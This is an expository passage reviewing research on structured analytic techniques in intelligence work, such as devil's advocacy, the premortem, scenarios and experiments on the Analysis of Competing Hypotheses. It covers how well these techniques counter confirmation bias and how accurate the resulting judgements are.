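Many challenge exercises share an idea with an experiment that Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published in 1984. In earlier work with Lee Ross, Lord and Lepper had students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better conducted, and both sides ended up more convinced of their views.

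In the 1984 experiment, telling some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference. The researchers told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This largely removed the bias. In a second experiment, students picked interview questions to test a guess about somebody's personality. Again, getting them to think about the opposite personality did more to correct their bias than telling them to be fair.

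This is good evidence about confirmation bias, because the students' standards for judging a study should not have depended on its result. However, the researchers didn't test whether anyone's beliefs about the death penalty became more accurate.

Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had come closer to that in 1980. They gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how sure they were of their choice. People who first wrote down a reason they might be wrong gave confidence ratings that better matched how often they were right. Writing down a reason in favour of their answer didn't help. The improvement in calibration was modest, and people didn't get more answers right.

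Asking people for too many reasons why a judgement might be wrong can backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways in which a historical event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they struggled to complete the list and concluded that there weren't many alternatives. A manager who demands ten objections to a judgement may therefore make the analysts more confident in it.

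### Devil's advocacy

A devil's advocate does the same for a group. According to the *RT Handbook v6*, the advocate states the opposite of the prevailing judgement and tries to prove it, first with the evidence the group already has, especially the parts it ignored, and then with any new evidence the advocate can find. The advocate also attacks the original judgement directly by pointing out faulty reasons, missing reasons and hidden assumptions.

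One purpose of devil's advocacy is to stop people from deferring to experts too soon, by giving someone permission to keep arguing. In the essay that Bruce reprinted, Davis describes how the chairman of the agencies' warning committee was ready to raise an alarm about the Middle East in two successive weeks before the October 1973 war. Both times he called in the CIA's regional experts and accepted their view that war was unlikely. He later explained that he covered the whole world and had only recently begun to read about the region in detail.

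William Colby, the director of central intelligence, tried to make such challenges routine after that war. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, reports that Colby told Kissinger the agencies must build "an automatic challenge" to the consensus into their work. In January 1974 Colby's deputy, General Daniel Graham, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham also suggested attaching a dissent labelled as artificial to estimates that passed unanimously every year.

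Colby's staff then spent most of the year on a proposal and interviewed the managers who would have to carry it out. Most of them opposed a permanent arrangement. Some said an advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows the advocate is playing a role. One official asked what the agencies could do with the result, other than tell policymakers to worry about a view that the agencies themselves rejected. A few managers accepted the idea for cases where the minority view, if true, would have very serious consequences. The staff also noticed that the options managers liked best were generally those least likely to have any effect. Nobody decided to set up the system.

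Later experiments supported the managers who called the role artificial. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which one member had been told to argue the other side. Some role-players privately held the view they argued, some privately rejected it, and some had real opinions that nobody knew. Sincere dissent led groups to more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of role-playing. In a related experiment, the team found signs that people who listened to a devil's advocate thought up more arguments for the view they already held. Artner and colleagues also mention studies in which devil's advocacy increased confidence in the preferred hypothesis.

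Students may not behave like professionals, but Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found something similar in 2002 with 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. The participants worked in groups of three and could ask for more information before making a decision. In some groups all three members had preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one had preferred a different option. The researchers had some groups use devil's advocacy. Groups that agreed from the start mostly asked for information that supported their choice. Real disagreement prevented this more effectively than devil's advocacy did.

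Devil's advocacy may still be better than no challenge. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled earlier laboratory experiments and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. Some of these experiments asked for predictions that the researchers could check, so this is one of the few findings here about accuracy. But the tasks were short and artificial, and the participants had less invested in the expert's recommendation than analysts have in a judgement they have defended for years.

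A manager who wants a challenge should therefore look first for somebody who really disagrees, and appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody does. Real dissent doesn't always help either. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about Iraq's nuclear programme, but the other agencies kept their view.

### Team A/Team B

When analysts already disagree, a manager can assign each view to a separate team. The *RT Handbook v6* describes a procedure in which each team builds the best case for one hypothesis, sets out its main assumptions, evidence and reasoning, and identifies missing information that would strengthen its case. The teams then present their cases, question each other and reply to criticism before a jury of colleagues. The jury considers how strong each case is and recommends what to research or collect next. If the positions are entrenched, the manager can make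 analysts argue for the side they normally oppose.

According to the manual, this should reduce friction between factions and show policymakers a disagreement that a joint paper might have blurred, but it takes so much time that it suits only important and long-running disputes.

The name "Team B" comes from a 1976 exercise in which the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed a panel of outsiders to write a rival estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The organisers picked people who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agency did. Anne Hessing Cahn, a political scientist who studied the exercise, found that Team B had greatly overestimated several Soviet programmes. It expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, for example, but the real number was 235. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, yet suggested that the Soviets might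 have deployed one anyway. Analysts made the same kind of inference about Iraq in 2002, so a challenge team can be as prone to this error as the analysts it challenges.

That was one exercise with a hand-picked team, so it provides little evidence about the procedure in general. The nearest laboratory equivalent is dialectical inquiry. Half of a group makes a recommendation and lists its assumptions, and the other half builds a rival recommendation on opposite assumptions. They then debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of MBA students work on a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or ordinary discussion aimed at consensus.

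Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of both kinds of challenge group above those of the consensus groups. They rated the assumptions from dialectical inquiry highest, so this experiment comes closest to indirect support for the key assumptions check. However, the ratings measured how good the work looked to the judges, not whether the recommendations would have succeeded. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together, which matters in an office where the same people must challenge each other repeatedly.

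Schwenk's pooled results were less clear for dialectical inquiry than for devil's advocacy. There is little evidence that a full contest between teams works better than a single critic, so the extra effort is hard to justify unless two real factions already exist.

### The premortem

In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised it, thought that people become too confident once they settle on a plan, and that colleagues with doubts often keep them to themselves. Asking everyone to explain a failure makes naming a problem a sign of skill, when it might otherwise look disloyal.

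The exercise takes 20 to 30 minutes. Everyone first makes sure they know the plan. The leader announces that the plan has ended in disaster, and each person spends several minutes alone writing down every cause they can think of. The leader then takes one cause at a time from each person in turn, while somebody writes them where everyone can see, until no causes are left. Nobody may dismiss an idea as silly. Afterwards the group revises the plan to deal with the most serious problems.

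Analysts can use it on a judgement as well as a plan. In 2002 a team could have imagined that inspectors had searched all of Iraq and found nothing, and asked how that could have happened. Somebody might have answered that Saddam had destroyed the weapons and was bluffing to deter Iran.

In support of the premortem, Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%, and many guides to the method repeat this. He was citing experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, but those experiments didn't measure correctness. The researchers asked people to explain imaginary events, so there were no true causes to compare the explanations with. People who treated the outcome as certain gave longer explanations, with more reasons that described specific happenings.

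Mitchell and her colleagues also found that certainty about the outcome mattered much more than whether the event was in the past or the future. The leader should therefore say that the plan has failed rather than ask what might go wrong.

In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how a premortem affects confidence in a plan. They gave 178 people a university's plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some carried out a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or wrote a general critique. Confidence fell most after the premortem.

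This fits Klein's view that the method counters overconfidence, but it could also be that imagining failure makes it seem more likely, whether or not the plan is any good. John Carroll found a similar effect in an experiment run before the 1976 American presidential election and published in 1978. He asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought that candidate more likely to win. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give people both sound and flawed plans and see whether a premortem lowers confidence more in the flawed ones. Veinott and her colleagues couldn't do this because they used only one plan.

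Collecting objections with a premortem takes little effort, and a team that finds a real flaw can fix it whether or not the exercise changes the team's confidence in the plan. But the team can't tell from the list of objections how likely the plan is to fail. For that, it needs a record of how often similar plans have failed, which is the basis of reference class forecasting.

### Writing scenarios

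Scenario writers describe in detail how an outcome could come about. In alternative futures analysis, they do this for four combinations of two uncertain forces. In a simpler version, which the *RT Handbook v6* calls "What If?" analysis, they assume that one event most colleagues think unlikely has happened. They choose a possible trigger, such as a leader's death, and work backwards from the event, stating what must have occurred at each stage. They then list signs that each stage is beginning and check for them regularly.

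Analysts use scenarios when they have stopped considering some outcomes. If they argue about whether an event could happen, they tend to end up agreeing that it couldn't. If they instead have to assume the event happened and explain how, they may notice a route they had overlooked.

A detailed story feels more likely than it is. Suppose a civil war requires a coup (30% likely), then a split in the army (50% likely after a coup), and then foreign weapons for the rebels (40% likely after a split). The probability of the whole sequence is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. Each step makes the next one easier to believe, so a reader may think the war is about as likely as the coup.

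Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting experts' political forecasts, described two experiments with scenarios in a 2005 book. He asked experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and of Japan. They raised their probabilities for the outcomes they had imagined without lowering the others enough, so the totals exceeded 100%. According to Artner and colleagues' summary of the experiments, writing scenarios made the predictions less accurate.

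The scenario exercise did more harm to experts who drew on many different ideas, normally Tetlock's better forecasters, than to those who relied on one big theory. The first group found it easier to believe in each new possibility. This is a problem for anyone who recommends scenarios as a cure for closed minds, since the experts harmed most were already open-minded.

Heuer and Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several possible futures, not to make predictions. RAND's review of intelligence papers offers some support, since papers that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes. But a policymaker who reads four vivid scenarios will form some idea of how likely each one is, whether or not the analysts meant to give one. Analysts can guard against this by writing down their probabilities before they start on the scenarios.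 If their probabilities have risen by the time they finish, they should be able to point to a fact they didn't know before.

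## Tests of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias and order effects

Heuer expected ACH to make analysts treat a favoured hypothesis like any other. A handful of experiments since 2000 have tested whether it does. Most measured confirmation bias, and two also looked for order effects. Other experiments have tested whether ACH makes probability judgements more accurate.

### What a fair test needs

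Researchers have to randomly assign analysts to use ACH or not. If analysts choose for themselves, the careful ones may choose ACH, and researchers will then mistake the effect of the analysts' care for an effect of the method.

A test also needs a control group that gets the same evidence and about as much time but doesn't use ACH. If the control group receives nothing else, the ACH group may do better only because its members spent half an hour thinking about bias beforehand. Giving the control group a lecture on bias lets researchers test whether ACH works better than a lecture.

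Researchers testing ACH need to define their measure of bias in advance. They can measure order effects fairly easily by giving people the same reports in different orders and comparing the final probabilities. Confirmation bias is harder to measure, because an analyst who doubts a report that contradicts her view may have good reason to. One solution is to ask analysts how strongly each report supports each hypothesis. The answer shouldn't depend on which hypothesis the analyst already believes, so if it does, that is a sign of bias.

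Finally, the experiment needs enough people. Individuals differ a lot in how biased they are, so in small groups chance can easily produce a difference or hide a real one. Researchers often express a method's effect as d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If ACH reduces bias by d = 0.4, the average ACH user is less biased than about 66% of people who don't use it. At d = 0.8, the figure is about 79%.

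Researchers need roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, meaning a difference so big that luck alone would produce one at least as big less than 5% of the time.

| People in each group | Effect the study has an 80% chance of detecting | Chance of detecting d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | d = 1.2 | about 15% |
| 25 | d = 0.8 | about 28% |
| 50 | d = 0.57 | about 51% |
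| 100 | d = 0.4 | about 80% |

If ACH reduces bias by d = 0.4 and ten teams each test it with 25 people per group, about seven of the teams will find no significant difference. If one team's groups had the same average, its 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) would run from a reduction in bias of d = 0.57 to an increase of d = 0.57. A null result from a study this small is therefore good evidence that ACH has no dramatic benefit, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

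Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. With 12 people in each group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.85 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.4, every significant result in ACH's favour will be more than twice that size.

### Folker's experiment and the USS Iowa experiment

In an experiment published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in January 2000, Robert Folker compared analysts using a structured method modelled on ACH with analysts working in their usual way. The Federation of American Scientists, which later publicised his paper, wrote that he had found significant advantages for the structured approach. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, call his results mixed because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not the other. Even if a method has no effect, two separate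 tests of it have about a 10% chance of producing at least one significant result.

Folker also measured correct answers rather than bias, so his analysts might have done better on that one problem for a reason other than reduced bias. Each problem had fewer than 20 items of evidence, far fewer than most analysts have to deal with.

Cheikes and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation MITRE, ran the first direct test of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. They randomly assigned 12 employees of a large research company to use ACH and 12 to work without it. Half of the 24 had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of nine and a half years.

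The participants had to judge what caused an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. There were three hypotheses: a crewman had rammed bags of powder into the gun too hard, friction had produced a spark of static electricity, or a crewman had planted a device. Nobody has conclusively established the cause. Everyone read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round divided 100 points among the hypotheses. The ACH group completed a tutorial, then rated each item against each hypothesis from −2 to +2 as they read it. The control group rated the items only at the end.

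The researchers chose the order of the evidence to mislead. The first 30 items contained nothing against any hypothesis and gave more support to ramming and sabotage than to friction. The later items included more evidence against ramming and sabotage. The researchers rated the complete evidence as favouring friction, which had 5.5 times as much support as opposition, compared with about 2.5 times for each of the other hypotheses.

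Both groups still had most confidence in ramming at the end. The ACH users' average confidence in friction rose from 23 to 32 points, while the control group's fell from 30 to 29. The difference of about ten points in ACH's favour (roughly d = 0.6) wasn't significant, but an experiment with 12 people in each group would miss a real effect of that size about seven times in ten.

However, the researchers also measured how much each person's confidence changed in the hypothesis they had favoured after the first 15 items. It changed by practically the same amount in both groups. This is the better measure of whether people clung to their first impressions, because it doesn't require them to agree with the researchers about which hypothesis the evidence supported, and many didn't.

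The participants' reluctance to change their minds is unusual. In most experiments on order effects, people give more weight to what they read last. Cheikes and colleagues suggest that people did so because those experiments used only a few items of evidence. If so, results from experiments with short lists may not apply well to analysts who read hundreds of reports over several months.

To measure confirmation bias, the researchers checked whether people who were more confident in a hypothesis after one round gave it higher ratings on the next round's evidence. The correlation between confidence and ratings, which would be zero without this bias, was 0.28 in the ACH group and 0.36 in the control group. Both groups showed bias, and the difference between them was not significant.

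Participants treated an item that the researchers had counted against a hypothesis as support for it, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. They agreed on whether an item supported a hypothesis or counted against it, but gave the item more weight when it suited them. This matters for ACH because the analyst who fills in the table also decides the weights.

The researchers then split the participants by experience, and here they found the effect that people usually cite in ACH's favour:

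| | Correlation with ACH | Correlation without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experience as an analyst | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

ACH made a large, statistically significant difference among people without experience, but no significant difference among experienced analysts, for whom Heuer designed the method.

The result for beginners is tentative. It depends on 12 people, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison; they just happened to recruit some former analysts. Their calculation also treated each person's nine correlations as separate observations, so five people counted as 45, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

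The timing of the ratings is another problem, because the control group rated the evidence after reaching a conclusion and may have adjusted the ratings to fit it. The researchers found no sign of this among the experienced analysts, but they couldn't check the beginners. For the beginners, they couldn't separate the effect of ACH from the effect of rating the evidence earlier.

ACH changed how people misread neutral items. When people in the control group misread one, they took it as support for a hypothesis 61 times out of 78. ACH users made at least as many mistakes, but theirs were split almost evenly, with 53 of 101 favouring a hypothesis. This may be a benefit of telling people to look for contrary evidence, but it isn't a reduction in confirmation bias, because the mistakes had no clear connection with what people already believed.

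A journal published the same experiment in 2008 under the same title, with Paul Lehner as first author, so "Cheikes 2004" and "Lehner 2008" count as one study of ACH.

### A test based on the Iraq intelligence

In a study published online in 2018, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence agencies. She based her problem on the WMD Commission's account of the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons, so participants had to deal with sources who might be dishonest, as real analysts do.

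In Whitesmith's experiment, ACH did not significantly change how many people showed order effects or confirmation bias, or how strongly confirmation bias affected their analysis. Whitesmith calculated that the experiment had a 78% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.8, but only a 45% chance at d = 0.5 and 23% at d = 0.3, so the result is evidence against a large benefit but doesn't rule out a small one.

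She also found that the possibility of deception influenced people's judgements of credibility more than anything else. In the Cabinet Office's version of ACH, participants recorded how credible each item was, but they had no guidance on how to decide, and their answers didn't affect the totals. In a case like Curveball's, an analyst could suspect that the main source was lying, write this down, and get the same ranking as a colleague who trusted him.

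Whitesmith disagrees with the MITRE team about what the Iowa experiment measured. She thinks the extra weight people gave to evidence for their current belief looks more like an effect of what they had read first. Confirmation bias and order effects are hard to separate, because early evidence creates a belief that may then affect how people interpret the rest. Researchers could separate them by persuading people of different hypotheses beforehand and then showing everyone the evidence in the same order.

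### Tests in which most people were not biased

Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, recruited 191 law students, enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.4. The students read about a criminal case with one main suspect and could then ask six questions from a list of 24. Half the questions led to incriminating information and half to exonerating information. Some students had learned about ACH, and the others had received general information about biases. The researchers expected students who had not learned about ACH to look for evidence of guilt.

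Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and considered the exonerating evidence more important. After reading the answers, both groups thought the suspect less likely to be guilty, and their estimates of guilt didn't differ significantly.

Despite its large sample, this isn't a strong test of ACH, because a method can't remove a bias that people don't have. Law students may be unusually alert to the danger of convicting an innocent person. The control group had also just read about bias, which might have made its members guard against it.

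Many of the students didn't carry out the method either. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table, and on average the group rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of a short course in ACH than about the effects of using ACH. The effects of the course may be more relevant to an agency deciding whether to pay for one.

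Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, filled in the table for participants to avoid the problem of people not using it. The table showed two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, marked as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable. The researchers chose the marks so that anyone who counted only supporting evidence would pick hypothesis A, while anyone who counted only contrary evidence, or weighed both kinds, would pick hypothesis B.

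In their first study, 161 students and staff at a British university saw this information in one of three formats:

| Format | Chose A, the answer that signals bias |
|---|---|
| ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows | 62% |
| Swapped layout, with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns | 39% |
| Plain text, listing the evidence for each hypothesis in turn | 67% |

The ACH layout did little or no better than plain text. It showed 5.5 percentage points less bias, but this could easily be luck, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 points more bias to 23 points less. The swapped layout did better than either. People were about equally likely to change their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, whichever of the three formats they saw.

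Dhami and colleagues think Heuer's row-by-row comparison makes the final judgement harder, because readers have to keep a running count for several hypotheses at once. In the swapped layout, they can read everything about one hypothesis along one row, in the direction they normally read, before moving on to the next.

If that explanation is right, analysts could fill in the table Heuer's way and then rotate it before drawing a conclusion, which takes seconds in a spreadsheet. But the finding comes from one problem with two hypotheses, and the researchers want others to repeat the study with different numbers of hypotheses and items of evidence. Participants also didn't have to think of the hypotheses or rate the evidence, so the study tested only the table's layout, not the whole of ACH.

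In their second study, the researchers gave the ACH layout to 62 Dutch military intelligence analysts and officer cadets on the first day of a training course. They added another problem so that they could also distinguish people who counted only contrary evidence from those who weighed both kinds. Of the participants, 66% weighed both, 19% counted only supporting evidence and 15% counted only contrary evidence. They had no training in ACH for the task, but they had some help because they saw the evidence in a completed table.

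When given the same problem in the same layout, 62% of the British university sample gave the answer that indicates bias, compared with 19% of the Dutch sample. The Dutch participants were older and mostly men, and did much better on a short test of whether people question an obvious but wrong answer. Whatever the reason for the gap, it is a reason not to assume that analysts have the same biases as students.

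When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, the participants who followed ACH's rule of counting only contrary evidence did worst. Of these participants, 33% switched to the other hypothesis when they should have, compared with 73% of those who counted only supporting evidence and 98% of those who weighed both. This suggests that an analyst who ignores supporting evidence may not notice when that evidence turns out to be unreliable. It doesn't prove that the rule makes people careless about credibility, because only nine participants followed it and they had chosen their own approach.

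### Using ACH in groups

Agencies often assign important questions to teams. *The CACHE Study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) tested what happens when people share ACH tables through a program called CACHE. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) gives the detailed results.

The researchers used the Iowa explosion again, with 80 items of evidence balanced so that an unbiased reader would end up giving each hypothesis about 33%. They made each of 27 students favour one hypothesis by assigning professional roles and controlling which evidence the students saw first. Nine students worked alone, nine worked in groups of three whose members all favoured the same hypothesis, and nine worked in groups of three whose members each favoured a different one. Group members worked at separate computers and could message one another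 and see one another's tables, but each made their own judgement.

| | Belief in the favoured hypothesis after the first quarter of the evidence | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 57% | 72% |
| Mixed groups | 56% | 47% |
| People working alone | 62% | 41% |

Although everyone used ACH, members of like-minded groups became more biased as they read balanced evidence. Mixed groups did much better than like-minded ones, but no better than people working alone. Pirolli suggests that the benefit of hearing other opinions roughly offset the extra effort of working together. People in both kinds of group complained of too little time, but those who worked alone did not.

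These numbers are less certain than they look because members of a group influence one another, so the nine students in each group condition are closer to three independent cases. But the result fits the experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, in which groups that agreed from the start looked mostly for information that supported their choice. A manager who assigns ACH to a team that already agrees has little reason to expect the table to make up for the lack of disagreement.

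The experiment can't show whether ACH reduced bias, because no group worked without it. Pirolli still concludes that the evaluations suggest ACH can mitigate confirmation bias. One reason is that the students' tables included 69% of the items that counted against a hypothesis, the same share as for supporting items. Heuer would have wanted this, but students without ACH might have done the same.

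The students' bias showed most clearly when they rated evidence as more important if it supported their favoured hypothesis, a tendency that was stronger in like-minded groups than in mixed ones. The 2004 Iowa experiment had found much the same thing. ACH makes people look at every item, but they can still rate the items in a biased way, which biases the totals. To counter this, a colleague who doesn't know which hypothesis the team favours could rate the evidence separately, but none of these experiments included that step.

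People tend to like ACH whether or not it helps them. In a classroom trial that Pirolli also describes, students at the Naval Postgraduate School rated its usefulness to intelligence analysts at 4.1 out of 5. The trial compared ACH on a computer with ACH on paper and found no difference in how many hypotheses or items of evidence the students considered. It had no group without ACH, so the students could only guess whether the method had improved their work.

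### If the bias is rarer than supposed

Dhami and colleagues argue that analysts may not need the protection ACH is supposed to give. Besides the Dutch results, they point to an earlier trial with 50 British analysts, in which a small minority counted only the supporting evidence, whether or not they had been trained in ACH. They also cite a survey in which 113 analysts reported using careful strategies at least as often as quick, intuitive ones at every stage of their work. The survey is weak evidence, since people don't necessarily know how they reason, and few would admit to being careless.

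Other research did find the bias in professionals. In 1989 Martin Tolcott, Freeman Marvin and Paul Lehner asked Army intelligence analysts, working in pairs, to predict which of three routes an enemy would use to attack. The analysts then received 45 more reports, which supported the two most likely routes equally. They generally became more confident in whichever route they had first chosen, and they gave more weight to reports that supported it. The former analysts in the Iowa experiment also showed confirmation bias, though less than the beginners.

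The researchers measured different things, which helps reconcile these findings. The Dutch participants had no stake in hypothesis A or B and no earlier judgement to defend. Their problem tested whether they ignored contrary evidence, and most didn't, but it couldn't show whether they would weigh evidence fairly after committing to an answer, as the Army analysts had. The analysts who wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq had held their view for years, so the Army experiment is probably the better guide to cases like theirs.

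So confirmation bias may be uncommon until analysts have taken a position. In that case, an agency that requires ACH for every report will spend much of its analysts' time correcting an error that few of them are making. It would do better to concentrate its use of ACH on long-standing judgements. Researchers should also confirm that participants are biased before testing whether ACH reduces the bias, and should include people who have had time to become attached to a conclusion.

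Requiring ACH could also do harm. If 100 analysts reasoned like the Dutch sample and training persuaded them all to count only the evidence against each hypothesis, 19 would stop relying on supporting evidence alone, but 66 who had been weighing both kinds would start ignoring the supporting evidence. In the trial with 50 analysts, most of those trained in ACH kept using supporting evidence, contrary to the method.

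## Tests of whether ACH makes probability judgements more accurate

Heuer wrote that ACH increases the odds of getting the right answer. A method could do that without reducing confirmation bias, for instance by helping analysts notice which evidence matters most. Researchers can test his claim only with problems whose answers they know. Folker's experiment had two such problems, but he recorded only whether analysts got them right. More recent experiments also ask for probabilities, which show how far off each judgement was.

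### A trial with 50 British analysts

David Mandel, of Canada's defence research agency, ran the most informative trial with Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami. They published its main results in 2018. They randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups of 25. One group took the organisation's half-day course in ACH and then had to follow its eight steps to work through a problem. The control group could approach the problem however they liked and took the course after the experiment. The analysts were 28 years old on average and had a little over a year's experience.

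The problem concerned an imaginary region with four tribes. Analysts learned what share of the population belonged to each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in each. For example, 10% of the Acanda and 90% of the Conda were under 40. They then read facts about a man picked at random from the region, including that he was under 40, did not practise a religion and spoke both local languages. To rule out deception, the instructions said that he had taken a truth serum. The analysts estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

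The fourth column below shows the correct probabilities, which the researchers calculated with Bayes' theorem, treating the 12 characteristics as independent of one another within each tribe. The third column leaves out the base rates, as if the tribes were equally common. The last column applies the ACH scoring rule. A characteristic scores −2 if only 10% of the tribe match the man on it, −1 if 25% do, and 0 if 40% or more do.

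| Tribe | Share of population (base rate) | Probability from the 12 characteristics alone | Correct probability, using both | Sum of negative ACH ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% | −7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% | −7 |

An analyst who ignored the base rates would name the Acanda, the rarest tribe, and one who ignored the man's characteristics would name the Dengo. All four tribes tie on their ACH totals, so the totals don't help. Counting a 40% match as mildly inconsistent would break the tie, but it would put the Dengo last when they are the second most likely tribe.

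The two groups' results are below. The error is the average gap between an analyst's probability for a tribe and the correct probability, so 0 is perfect.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking and the correct one | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
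| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Both groups did badly. An analyst who gave every tribe 25% would have had an error of only 0.13, and one who copied the base rates would have had 0.10.

The ACH group's error was larger (d = 0.43), but not significantly so (p = .14, meaning luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven). The researchers wrote that analysts left to work in their own way performed better, which is a stronger claim than their data justify. The 95% confidence interval runs from an error 0.02 smaller with ACH to one 0.11 larger. The trial therefore doesn't show that ACH does harm, but it makes a substantial benefit on this kind of problem unlikely.

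Much of the error came from probabilities that did not add up to 100%. When the researchers asked only whether the man's tribe was friendly or hostile, the two answers added up to 95% in the ACH group and 98% in the control group, so the analysts seem to have understood that probabilities should total 100%. They lost track of this when they judged four tribes one at a time. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. People give several specific possibilities more probability in total than they give the general possibility that covers them all. ACH's eight steps do not include checking the total.

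Probabilities that were too high overall accounted for 73% of the ACH group's error and 50% of the control group's, a significant difference. Once the researchers had rescaled everyone's answers to total 100%, the two groups were about equally accurate. ACH users also didn't rank the tribes significantly better than the control group did, which weakens a possible defence that ACH is only meant to rank hypotheses and that the trial penalised its users for something else.

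### Better ratings of evidence, but no better conclusions

ACH did greatly improve how accurately analysts rated the usefulness of each characteristic for identifying the man's tribe (d = 1.59). The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the ratings with how much each characteristic actually raises the chance of choosing correctly. The man's age is very useful, for example, but his having a job is not, because few people in any tribe have one. No other experiment on the method has found such a clear benefit.

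We would expect this from Heuer's row-by-row comparison, but it didn't lead to better answers. In the control group, analysts who rated the evidence well also tended to give more accurate probabilities (rating quality and error correlated at −0.42). In the ACH group, the correlation was only −0.10. With 25 people in each group, two correlations can easily differ this much by chance, so the difference is suggestive at most.

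The researchers' tentative explanation is that ACH directs attention to the rows of the table and then combines the evidence in each column with a crude sum. If they are right, the problem lies in step 5, and an agency could keep the row-by-row comparison and replace the sum. The swapped table in the 2024 experiment by Dhami and colleagues, which let people read all the evidence on one hypothesis together, offers some support for this explanation.

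### What the analysts did with the method

The trial's participants also wrote down their reasoning. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) coded these notes to find out how closely participants had followed the method.

The ACH users often didn't follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 based their conclusion solely on evidence against each hypothesis, as the method requires, while 19 added up the evidence for and against. Only 11 reordered their table by how diagnostic each item was, and 10 didn't check whether a few critical items could change the result. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own revised table, whereas all 16 control analysts whose notes allowed the comparison reached conclusions that matched their earlier working.

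Only one of the 25 newly trained ACH users applied the ratings consistently from item to item, compared with four of the nine control analysts whom the researchers could assess. The comparison favours the control group because it includes only those control analysts who chose to invent a scoring scale and used it clearly enough for someone else to check. Still, the inconsistency among ACH users should concern an agency that adopts ACH to make reasoning more uniform.

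ACH users were also significantly less likely to use base rates. Only three did, compared with 13 of the 25 control analysts. Both groups were given the figures, but people working through ACH's eight steps may assume that whatever the steps leave out doesn't matter. Analysts who assumed that here would choose the Acanda, who had only an 8% chance of being the right answer.

Analysts in the control group did some of what ACH teaches without being trained in it. Sixteen of the 25 drew a table without being told to, and 14 of those put hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. All 25 considered all four tribes, but the problem named the tribes, so this is weak evidence about whether analysts think of enough hypotheses in real work. The researchers had also told the control group to consider the likelihood of every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic items and say why they rejected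 the alternatives. The trial therefore compared ACH with a short reminder to do some of the same things, and the reminder worked about as well.

Because so few people followed the method exactly, the trial measured the effect of teaching and requiring ACH rather than of using it perfectly. That is probably more useful for an agency to know. According to Dhami and colleagues, army intelligence officers in a 2007 study also resisted using ACH after training and repeated instructions. Even official guidance departs from Heuer's method. In the British Ministry of Defence's handbook, analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up all the scores. This arguably improves the method by bringing supporting evidence back in, but it means that two analysts who both say they used ACH may have done quite different calculations.

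### Judgements before and after ACH

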